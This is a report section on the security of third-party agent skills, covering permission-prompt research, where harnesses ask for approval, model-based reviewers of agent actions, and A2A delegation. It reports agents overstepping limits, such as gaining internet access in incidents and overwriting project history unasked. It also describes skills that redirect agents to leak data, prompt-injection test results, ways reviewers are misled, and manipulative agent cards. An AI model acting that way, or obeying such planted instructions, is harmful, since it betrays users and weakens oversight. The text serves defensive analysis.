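Frequent testing can make tests less thorough. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because short deadlines had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A change of graders can also distort comparisons over time. In Zhang and Esposito's data, two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. A developer that repeats a test after new skills appear should keep the tasks and graders the same, and rerun the model without skills to separate their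 effect from other changes.

Triggers could make the schedule more efficient. A developer might run a cheap screening test each month on new skills in a few dangerous subjects, and begin a full assessment if any skill raised the score by more than, say, a third of the remaining margin. In the earlier example, with 10.5 points left before the threshold, a gain of more than 3.5 points would trigger the assessment. But the screening could miss a dangerous skill that someone keeps private or shares only with friends.

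A trigger based on skills would matter most when a developer stops releasing models. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. During the pause, people can still publish skills for the models already in use, but without new public releases there are fewer occasions for an assessment outside the regular schedule.

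### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch skills that no tester thought to try. A developer that hosts its own model can look through the skills that agents load for ones on dangerous subjects, and then test the popular ones. Agents use far fewer skills than the registry contains, so the developer has much less to check. This takes computing power and reduces users' privacy, since the developer would be searching their conversations.

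Anthropic's first scan for more incidents like those of July covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from its own tests, training and other work. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

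The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though it was searching its own records and knew what to look for. A dangerous skill in customers' conversations would probably be harder to spot, especially if the dangerous part were in a script. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first harmful use, so it works best for skills that spread gradually.

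When a model's weights are public, the developer loses most of these later remedies. It can still test new skills against its own copy, but it can't monitor other people's agents or add safeguards to copies already downloaded. The margin at release then has to cover every skill that anyone will write for as long as people use the model.

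## What people do when apps and browser extensions ask for permission

Someone who installs a phone app or a browser extension also has to decide how far to trust a stranger's software. Researchers have studied those decisions since 2011, sometimes on people's own phones and computers.

Phones have used two designs for permission requests. In the first, the user sees a list at installation of everything the app may ever access, and either accepts it all or doesn't install the app. In the second, the user sees a request when the installed app first tries to use something, such as the user's location, and can refuse but keep the app. iPhones used the second design early on, while Android used the first until version 6.0, in 2015.

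### A list at installation

An Android permission gives an app access to a particular resource. For example, an app needs permission to send text messages. In 2011 Google didn't review Android apps, so it relied on each app's permission list to alert people if the app requested too much access.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether people looked at the list of permissions when they installed an app. In a survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had done so the last time they installed one. People may exaggerate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched 25 users in person as they installed a coupon app. Of the 24 who had previously installed apps on their own, four looked at the permissions. Ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

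Few people understood the permissions either. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about them correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. In interviews, 25 participants went through the permissions of an app on their own phone and then said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine were right, which is no better than guessing. Three of the four whose app could do this said it couldn't.

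Some participants had stopped paying attention to permission warnings. Three of the ten who knew about the permission list but didn't look at it said they used to. Another participant had worried about apps knowing her location until she saw how many asked for it. These are only a few people, but warnings appeared for about 90% of apps, so users had many chances to get used to skipping them.

The list did help five of the 25, who could describe a time when permissions had put them off an app. Almost everyone read user reviews, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues suggested that a few expert users might be able to protect the rest this way. The same could work for skills if people who read them published what they found, which users can't learn from an install count.

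### A question at first use

Android's designers chose to list permissions at installation because they feared that people who saw too many questions would start agreeing to all of them. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the list too. People also can't tell at installation which feature needs which permission, whereas the reason is obvious when a map asks for their location while they search for a route. Researchers therefore argued for asking during use, as Android began to do in 2015. Felt and colleagues supported part of this argument, but they opposed letting people refuse individual permissions until people understood permissions better.

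Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. Afterwards, they showed participants screenshots from that week and told them what data an app had requested at that moment. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the app didn't seem to need the data. For example, one participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed his location.

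People would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% from apps in the background. In one case, a participant was playing Solitaire while Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location. Asking only at first use doesn't handle this well, because someone may agree when the request makes sense without realising that the app will use the permission at other times. Asking every time would be unworkable, because apps obtained sensitive data, mostly locations, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested asking only when the combination of app, data and circumstances is new.

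Their participants answered in hindsight, with nothing to lose by refusing. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded real decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, on their own phones, over 30 days. These participants refused 16.7% of the time, about half the rate in the hindsight study. Part of the gap probably comes from the different mix of requests. Participants also had something to lose by refusing, and their most common reason for agreeing was that they wanted a feature that needed the permission. *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), an earlier US study, found a similar refusal rate of 16%, and its participants were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted.

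People refused 26.9% of the permission requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had expected. They refused 7.1% of requests that the app explained, compared with 15.4% of the others.

The 7.1% refusal rate for requests with explanations leaves out people who refused before Android asked them. Some apps explain a request in their own window, with a "Not Now" button, and a user who presses it never reaches Android's prompt. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in English-language messages. They also recorded 1,804 explanations that did lead to a decision, about 128 of them refusals. Combining the two groups gives 668 refusals out of 2,344, or about 28%. This rough calculation suggests that explanations may mostly move refusals from Android's prompt to the app's own window.

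A persuasive explanation is useful only if it is accurate. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which many of the stated purposes were wrong. When an agent recommends a skill, it writes the explanation itself, perhaps from the skill author's description.

A refusal rate also shows only how often people say no. Neither Wijesekera and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues measured how often people refused harmful apps.

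### Questions that people can ignore

Websites also ask for permissions. In Chrome on a computer, the prompt appears below the address bar and doesn't block the page. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million Chrome installations. Users ignored 42.7% of the prompts for the four most common permissions, dismissed 33.9%, allowed 14.6% and denied 8.8%.

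This is very different from the Android results, where people agreed about 83% of the time. But people choose their apps, whereas a website may ask for something seconds after they arrive. How often people agree also depends heavily on the type of request. The table shows how often users allowed each type, depending on whether they had interacted with the page in the previous five seconds.

| Permission | Allowed without a recent action | Allowed after a recent action |
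|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10.4% | 19.9% |
| Location | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Microphone | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Camera | 66.8% | 70.3% |

In Harbach's survey of 25,706 users, those who had just done something on the page didn't find the decision noticeably easier or give noticeably more rational reasons for it. Good timing can therefore lead more people to agree without helping them make better decisions.

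About 84% of these prompts appeared without a recent action by the user. Harbach points out that Apple and Google can enforce rules about permission prompts when they review apps, while nobody reviews websites this way. A store's review can therefore improve the prompts people see as well as keep out bad software.

Google is still trying to interrupt users less often. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) announced a less intrusive notification request in Chrome on Android to address "prompt fatigue". If the user doesn't answer, the request expires and the site can't send notifications. With Vercel's `-y` flag, by contrast, skills are installed without the user's confirmation.

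### Extensions that change after approval

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser. Many extensions ask for access to every website, which Chrome describes as permission to "read and change all your data on the websites you visit". An ad blocker needs this access to remove advertisements, but could also use it to read a password. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) found such broad site permissions in 35.2% of the Chrome and Firefox extensions it analysed.

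Popular extensions are even more likely to ask for broad access. In *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*, Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021) found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to all sites. Of the 353 extension users they surveyed, only 35% remembered ever seeing a permission dialogue like Chrome's. Although 85% used an ad blocker, 40% thought an ad blocker couldn't read their passwords, and about half didn't know whether it could.

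Kariryaa and colleagues then tested what each person knew about extensions' abilities before and after seeing a dialogue from Chrome, Firefox or Safari. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average score rose only from 1.69 to 2.05. Safari's dialogue, which mentions passwords and credit cards, did worse than Chrome's more general wording. The scores may partly reflect suspicion rather than knowledge, because every ability in the test was real and someone who believed extensions could do anything would have scored full marks.

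Chrome normally updates extensions without asking the user. But if an update adds a permission with a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Chrome for Developers' *Permission warning guidelines*. The Chrome team explained in the forum thread *Chrome is disabling the extension after update* (2017) that this stops extensions from quietly gaining more access.

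Chrome applies the rule strictly. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (2025), a developer named Idrees complained that a small bug fix had disabled his extension. Someone pointed out in response that the update had added access to one new address, on the user's own computer.

However, the rule covers only what an extension can do. An extension that can already read every page can start stealing data without any new permission. It can also be sold, and Make Tech Easier notes that the buyer keeps the permissions users gave the seller.

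The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developer of QuickLens, an extension with 7,000 users that searched the screen with Google Lens, put it up for sale two days after publishing it. A new owner took over on 1 February 2026, and a malicious update followed on 17 February. The update kept the original features but removed some of the browser's protections and fetched new code from an outside server every five minutes. That code never appeared in the extension's files, so a reviewer reading them would have seen nothing obviously harmful. Chrome would not have asked users for approval unless the update added a permission with a new warning.

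Users can't inspect every update, so the store has to do much of the checking, and it often misses bad extensions. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) found that extensions that were malicious, broke the store's policies or had security flaws stayed available for years and affected almost 350 million users. Google replied that less than 1% of extensions contained malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. Both claims can be true, because a few bad extensions can have many users. In *Time Is of the Essence*, Olsson (2026) reports that malicious extensions still routinely survive review for months or years.

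A better skills registry would have to check each new version of a skill and anything the skill downloads while it runs. OpenAI's review of ChatGPT plugins did not cover these either.

### Where the comparison with skills breaks down

Phone permissions cover a fixed list of resources, and the operating system enforces them. A skill, by contrast, is mostly text that redirects an agent that already has permissions. The contract-tidying skill from the earlier example, which emails drafts to an outside address, needs no new permission if the agent can already send email. An Android-style permission list for that skill could therefore be empty even though the skill could do serious harm.

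Chrome's rule about updates wouldn't help here either. A new version of the skill could change one sentence so that each draft goes to someone other than the user's manager, without requesting more access. A harness can restrict the agent, for example by blocking outgoing email, but then legitimate skills can't send email either. Running a skill's scripts in a separate sandbox with fixed permissions could make them more like an app, but it wouldn't control what the agent does after reading the skill's instructions.

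One advantage of skills over apps is that people can read them. Android users had to guess what an app might do with "full Internet access", whereas a skill's instruction to "email each draft to this address" is clear to anyone who reads it. This only helps if someone reads the skill, and scripts are harder to understand than instructions.

Agents may also ask for permission far more often than phones do. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study each made about 21 permission decisions in a month, and an agent that fetches several skills per task could ask for that many approvals in a day. If the user is busy with something else, each request will have little context, like Spotify's scan during the game of Solitaire. The phone studies can't show how people would respond to such frequent requests, so studies of people approving coding agents' actions are a more direct guide.

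## Where approval of a skill should sit

A harness can stop an agent and ask for approval at six points, from the first search for a skill to a later update of the one it chose. An early stop can prevent more harm, but the person answering knows less. People also pay less attention when asked often, as the phone studies found.

### Six places to stop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to enter 40 scanned invoices into an online accounting service. The agent searches a registry three times, reads four skills and saves one. That skill includes a script, which the agent runs once per invoice. The skill also needs the bookkeeper's password and a connection to the accounting service. Its author publishes a new version every month.

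| Stop | What a person can examine | Harm still avoidable | Questions in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The query | All of it, including a query that reveals something confidential | 3 |
| Reading | The skill's source and text | Anything the agent would do because of the text | 4 |
| Saving | Every file in the folder | Damage by scripts, and effects on later sessions | 1 |
| Running the script | The command and the code | Damage by the script | 1, or 40 if the harness asks every time |
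| Using the password and connection | The account and the destination | Theft of data and misuse of the account | 2 |
| Updating | The changes since the last version | Anything the new version adds | 1 a month |

There is little point in asking the bookkeeper to approve each search. They would see only a few words, such as "import scanned invoices", and couldn't tell which skills the search would return.

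Requiring approval before an agent reads a skill is more useful, but asking about every candidate would discourage agents from comparing skills. Reading a skill can also trigger shell commands. In Claude Code, a skill's text may contain commands that the program runs before Claude sees the text, replacing them with their output. Anthropic gives the example of a skill that inserts a project's latest changes this way, and offers a setting that turns these commands off.

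Once a skill is installed, Claude Code and Codex let the model load it without asking, unless the user or the skill's author has changed the default. OpenClaw, another agent harness, lets users list the skills each agent may use, but allows all of them if there is no list. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, which hosts GitHub's Copilot agent, is stricter about skills from an MCP server. According to Microsoft's *Use Agent Skills in VS Code*, the user has to allow these separately, even after trusting the server, and can do so for one session or permanently.

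Saving is the best single point for a review, because the person can examine the exact files the agent will use. Products handle it very differently:

- Codex normally has to ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that commands have no network access by default, so downloading a skill needs approval. If a project already has an `.agents` folder, where Codex looks for skills, the agent can't write to it freely either.
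- GitHub's command-line program, which GitHub (2026) extended in April to install skills for Copilot, Claude Code and other agents, has a command for previewing a skill first. The user has to choose to run it.
- Replit relies on its own audits for the skills in its picker and on the user for all others.
- OpenClaw tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. Its install command only downloads the folder. A built-in scanner can block dangerous installers for the extra software a skill needs, but it doesn't check this download.

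OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, scans skills and shows the result before installation. But the security group Unit 42 found five malicious skills there that the scans had not blocked, which is one reason to want another check.

pnpm asks for approval without interrupting. It finishes installing a library and lists any skills that are waiting, and the person can run `pnpm approve` later. Work continues without the skills in the meantime.

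If the harness asks for approval when the agent first runs a script, the bookkeeper can learn almost nothing from a command such as `python import.py` unless the harness also shows the code. Codex has a separate approval category for skills' scripts, which users can set to refuse automatically. But in Claude Code and Copilot, a skill's author can remove the approval request by listing tools in the `allowed-tools` field. GitHub warns users not to pre-approve the shell for a skill they haven't reviewed. In Claude Code, the permission ends with the user's next message, although the skill's instructions remain. For skills in a project's folder, the permission takes effect only after the user has trusted the project, but Vercel's find-skills installs skills in the user's home directory instead.

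The question about a password or connection is the easiest to answer, because the bookkeeper knows which accounting service the invoices should go to. Codex blocks the network until someone allows it, but according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, Copilot's sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach) allows outgoing connections by default. In Claude Code, a rule that limits the web-fetching tool to one site doesn't stop a shell command from contacting another, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

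Harnesses also differ in when they ask for passwords. Hermes Agent asks for a missing password only when the skill loads. OpenClaw reads passwords from its settings and makes them available to its own process at the start of each run, before the agent has chosen a skill. An OpenClaw user therefore approves the use of a password when they enter it, perhaps weeks before the run.

Updates get the least scrutiny. pnpm records approval for a whole package, including every skill in every later version. A library that had one harmless skill when the user approved it could later add another, and the agent would get it without further approval. OpenClaw and GitHub's program each have a command that updates all skills at once, though GitHub's skips any skill the user has pinned to one version, according to *gh-skill-update*. Hermes Agent handles skills in a trusted project more carefully. According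 to Nous Research, it scans them again whenever their content changes and hides any that look dangerous.

### Skills that nobody installs

Suppose the bookkeeper's harness requires approval only when the agent saves a skill. The agent could fetch the text of the invoice skill from GitHub, follow its instructions, and write a similar script itself. The harness would not require approval because the agent never saved the skill, even though all of the work was based on the stranger's instructions.

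Any agent that can read web pages can do this. Replit also lets users apply a skill to a single message without installing it, but in that case a person picks the skill.

Moving approval to the moment of loading helps only if the harness can tell that the agent is loading a skill. It can recognise its own loading command, but a skill's text fetched from the web looks much like any other page of instructions. Codex's default web search returns stored copies of pages instead of live ones, so an attacker's last-minute change is less likely to get through, but a stored page can still contain a skill.

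A harness should therefore require approval the first time an agent uses a stranger's skill, whether or not the agent saves it, and again before the agent uses a new password or contacts a new destination. The second approval step still works if the harness fails to detect the skill. It would not catch a skill that makes the agent do bad work without contacting anyone, for example by entering every invoice under the wrong tax code.

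A harness needn't repeat the first question each time the agent reads the same skill. The program that Yin and colleagues built checks on every use whether the publisher has changed the text. Their protocol uses this check to fetch the new version, but a harness could use it to ask again only when the text has changed.

### How people supervise coding agents

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts are about routine commands that should be approved, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

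Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

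The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and people may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative that did better in this study. But the refusal rate was so low that people could be much more careful and still miss most dangerous commands.

Users seem more engaged when they are asked about the work itself. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger. Still, the contrast suggests that a question about a skill should read more like a plan. "This skill will read your invoices and send the totals to this address" gives the bookkeeper something to judge, which a skill's name and install count do not.

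People hand over more decisions to AI agents as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber reports that in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. According to The Greek Courier's copy of the study, part of the rise may come from users learning to set up Claude Code the way they wanted, since it required manual approval by default at the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, which they can do only while they are present.

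Many people also give agents far broader standing permissions than they need. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with `python`. That rule would let the invoice skill's script run without a prompt.

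### Asking every time

A person may know things that no program can work out, such as whether a client has agreed to have its invoices uploaded. Anthropic concedes that its automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The objection is that few people stay careful for long. Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts can make an agent less safe, because frustrated users switch to full access or write very broad rules. Asking at every stop in the invoice example, including each run of the script, would mean 50 questions in one job. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands at about that point.

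A harness can ask the user to approve each skill without asking them to approve every action. For someone who adds two or three skills a month, this is a small burden, and the requests are rare enough to get some attention. The approach stops working once an agent fetches several skills for each task.

### Asking only about unknown sources or new powers

This rule saves people's attention for decisions they haven't already made. The bookkeeper would approve a publisher once and be asked again only when a skill from another publisher appeared or an approved skill tried to contact a new address. VS Code's separate approval for each server's skills and Hermes Agent's one-time trust of a project work roughly like this.

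Its weakness is that a skill from a known source can become dangerous without needing any new power. For example, an update to the contract-tidying skill could change the address it emails drafts to. An approval like pnpm's does not protect against this.

The harness could ask for approval again whenever a skill's text changes. But someone with 30 skills that each change once a month would then get about one question a day, often about a corrected spelling mistake. A scanner could filter out the trivial changes, as Hermes Agent does for project skills, but it might also let through a change that matters, such as a new email address. Pinning skills to approved versions is safer, but it delays useful corrections until someone reviews them.

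### Keeping an approved list

An organisation can have a few skilled people review each skill once for everybody. Suppose 500 employees each use 20 skills, and reading one takes four minutes. If each employee reads their own, the total is about 667 hours. If all those skills come from a shared set of 300, a central team could spend two hours on each and take only 600 hours.

Companies now have better tools for enforcing such a list. On 6 August 2026, GitHub published Agent Plugins 1.0 with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer. The open standard defines how to package skills and MCP servers into one plugin that works in several harnesses. It leaves controls over what employees may install to each harness.

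GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes three main settings for Copilot. `enabledPlugins` installs or blocks particular plugins for everyone, `extraKnownMarketplaces` adds sources, and `strictKnownMarketplaces` limits installation to sources the company manages. Without that last setting, developers can install plugins from a public marketplace that is available by default. The company approves MCP servers in a separate list, by address, command or name. An approved server can still change later, so the company has to keep monitoring it.

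Some software projects have no such controls but do record where skills come from. *Third-Party Agent Skills*, a policy for Google's app-building toolkit Flutter, requires a separate folder for each source repository, a copy of its licence, and a lock file that the install command generates. These records make a skill easier to trace, but the policy doesn't require anyone to judge whether the skill is safe.

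Approved lists can be slow and easy to get around. An employee who needs a new skill today may paste it into the chat, and an agent may read it from the web. A company can close part of this gap by also limiting the agent's network access. In its own set-up, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees could still paste in skills, but they would at least know that they were adding something. Reviewing requested skills quickly would also give them less reason to avoid the list.

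### Letting a second model judge

In this arrangement, a separate model reviews risky actions before they run. It allows most of them. When it blocks one, it returns a reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The harness prompts a person only if the agent can't find one.

Having a model review actions greatly reduces interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewing model in the coding program Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7%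 of chats have at least one interruption. Cursor's reviewing model can also open a script before it decides, which few people would do for each command.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%. People had approved 800 of those 937. Of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, people blocked only six and missed the other 110. Adding a person to check everything the reviewer approved would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have brought back all the approval prompts.

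Anthropic made this automatic mode the default in August for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the systems may not flag both kinds of session equally often.

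The main objection is that the reviewing model may not detect its own mistakes, so the cases it should refer to a person never reach one. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17%, or about nine, of an earlier set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer, and that it never sees what an agent does inside the sandbox. They don't consider it protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

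These reviewers also judge actions, and may never read the skill behind them. Anthropic designed its reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the text the agent reads, so that hidden instructions can't influence it. A separate check looks for such instructions. The reviewer should work well if the agent follows a skill's instruction to email a contract to a stranger, because the user never asked for that. It does little to catch the wrong tax codes, since each entry looks like the work the bookkeeper requested.

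Tests with hidden instructions give only partial reassurance. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 720 attacks on agents that read hostile web pages and other material. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in automatic mode, which includes a reviewer. Without the reviewer, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting successful attacks from 19.0% to 5.8%. A malicious skill may be harder to resist than a hostile web page, because the agent loads a skill to follow its instructions.

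The harness could refer a case to a person whenever the reviewer detects a serious danger and the user hasn't named that exact action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits, so this rule might produce many extra questions.

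### Which rule fits which setting

A hobbyist who adds a few skills a month should be asked to approve each skill once, at its first use, with a plain summary of what it does and where it sends data. After that, a second model can handle approval of routine actions, and the harness should prompt the hobbyist again only for new passwords, new destinations and changed instructions. This would probably protect the hobbyist better than fifty separate prompts.

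A company has enough users to justify an approved list with pinned versions and someone responsible for reviewing updates. It should also restrict its agents' network access, because a list alone doesn't stop them from reading other skills. A second model is useful for checking what agents do with approved skills, but payments and changes to important systems should still go to a person who understands them. Anthropic recommends human review for such high-stakes changes.

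An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so it should use only skills that someone approved beforehand. Hermes Agent's scheduled jobs, for example, use project skills only if the user has already trusted the project, and they never trust a new project themselves. When Claude Code runs unattended in automatic mode, it stops after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Vercel's `-y` flag removes the last chance to refuse a skill, so it fits this setting only if a person has already chosen the skill and its version.

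These recommendations rely on studies of commands, because the published approval figures for coding agents don't cover skills separately. A better experiment would give people a mix of good and malicious skills during real work, and vary whether they saw only a name, a summary or the full text. It would measure how many good skills they refused as well as how many malicious ones they caught. A second experiment would test the reviewing models on skills that cause harm through work that looks ordinary, such as applying the wrong tax codes. Someone other than the companies selling these products should run both.

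## Sending the task to a remote agent instead

An agent that can't do part of a task can find an agent that someone else runs, send it that part and use the result, without installing anything. The bookkeeper's agent from the last section, for example, could send the 40 scanned invoices to an accounting firm's agent.

The main standard for sending tasks to remote agents is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google published it in April 2025 and that June gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026. A minor update, 1.0.1, followed in May, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a project that builds open directory and identity software for agents. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that also looks after the Model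 Context Protocol.

### One delegated task, step by step

1. The accounting firm publishes an agent card on its website, at the fixed path `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card gives the agent's name, description, network addresses and login requirements. It also lists the agent's "skills", but in A2A a skill is only a short advertisement for something the agent can do, not a folder of instructions.
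2. The bookkeeper's agent, known as the client, fetches the card. It needs the firm's web address, a registry or a stored setting to find it. The client's model reads the descriptions and decides whether the agent suits the job.
3. The client sends a message, which can include text, files and links. No field in the message states which advertised skill the client is requesting, so the firm's agent has to infer that from the text.
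4. The firm's agent either answers immediately or opens a task with its own ID. The task can then be in progress, finished, failed, cancelled, rejected, or paused until the client supplies information or authorisation. The client can check on it repeatedly, keep a connection open or ask for notifications.
5. The result comes back as an "artifact", such as a spreadsheet of entries. The client's model reads it and carries on.

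Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the client never sees the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* made it a goal for agents to cooperate without access to each other's internal state. This lets companies work together without revealing their methods, but the bookkeeper's agent can't tell which skills the firm's agent has installed, or whether it forwards the invoices to a third agent.

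A publisher can sign its card so that a client can confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it. Signing is optional, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the card's claims are true. Ghumare advises developers to check the signature and decide separately whether to trust the publisher.

### Three directories

A2A has no standard registry, so several groups have designed their own.

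*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a network of agent registries run by different organisations. Every search must name a skill, such as summarising text, from a shared classification, and can also name a field, such as healthcare. The directory computes each record's identifier from the record's contents, so changing a record changes its identifier and a client can detect tampering. An optional signature shows where the record came from, but neither check shows whether the agent can summarise a medical report. Searches can also filter for agents that passed a safety evaluation, but publishers write their own records, so a careful client would want to see the evaluation itself.

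*Beyond DNS* (2025) calls the NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized AI) index a "quilt" of registries. An entry can describe an agent directly or point to a company's own registry. In the second case, the company handles identity and verification, so the listing's reliability depends on that company.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives administrators a record of their company's own agents. Agents that the company builds with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry appear in it automatically, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). It doesn't help an agent find one that belongs to someone outside the company.

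### Announced support and measured use

Reliable figures for the size or use of these directories are hard to find, but Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, in *We Have All the Cards* (2026), looked for A2A agents on the open web. They requested an agent card from each of 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one per 116,000 domains. In April, the Linux Foundation announced in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that more than 150 organisations supported the standard, but an organisation can do so without offering a public agent.

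The count of 310 excludes agents that companies use privately, some of which may be heavily used. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and agents inside apps, and that the messaging app WeChat is adopting it so that people can start messages and calls through an assistant. The foundation promotes the protocol and gives no traffic figures. Both examples are arrangements between partners that know each other. An open market in which agents hire unfamiliar agents barely exists yet, while more than a million skill listings are already available to them.

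Some publishers are already writing for the agents that will read their cards. Two reviewers labelled the 310 cards from their text alone and judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The card they judged malicious was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent and contained the claim that "Einstein should be the top recommendation" for such work. This wording is much like Expedia's 2023 description for ChatGPT and may be no more than pushy marketing.

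### How agents choose other agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study these choices. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, which represented either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. Its score for each purchase was

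utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the usual price of the items. If a meal normally costs $20, paying $18 for one that meets every requirement scores 40 − 18 = 22. Paying $15 at a restaurant without the required parking scores −15.

The agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. This gives businesses a reason to answer quickly rather than improve their price or quality. In a related test of search order, the businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one.

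Another experiment suggests that accepting early offers can leave customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that contacting more unsuitable businesses brought in more poor early offers, which the agents accepted. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more offers before accepting one.

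An agent also has to choose which remote agent to contact. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 real agents from the GPT Store and two other marketplaces. They ran 20 promising candidates on each of 2,952 specific requests, and a language model graded the answers. The best search method ranked a suitable agent first for 38% of these requests, but for only 23% of broader goals. (The paper labels these as top-five results, but they only make sense for the first result.) The true rates may be higher, because an agent they didn't run on a request couldn't count as suitable for it.

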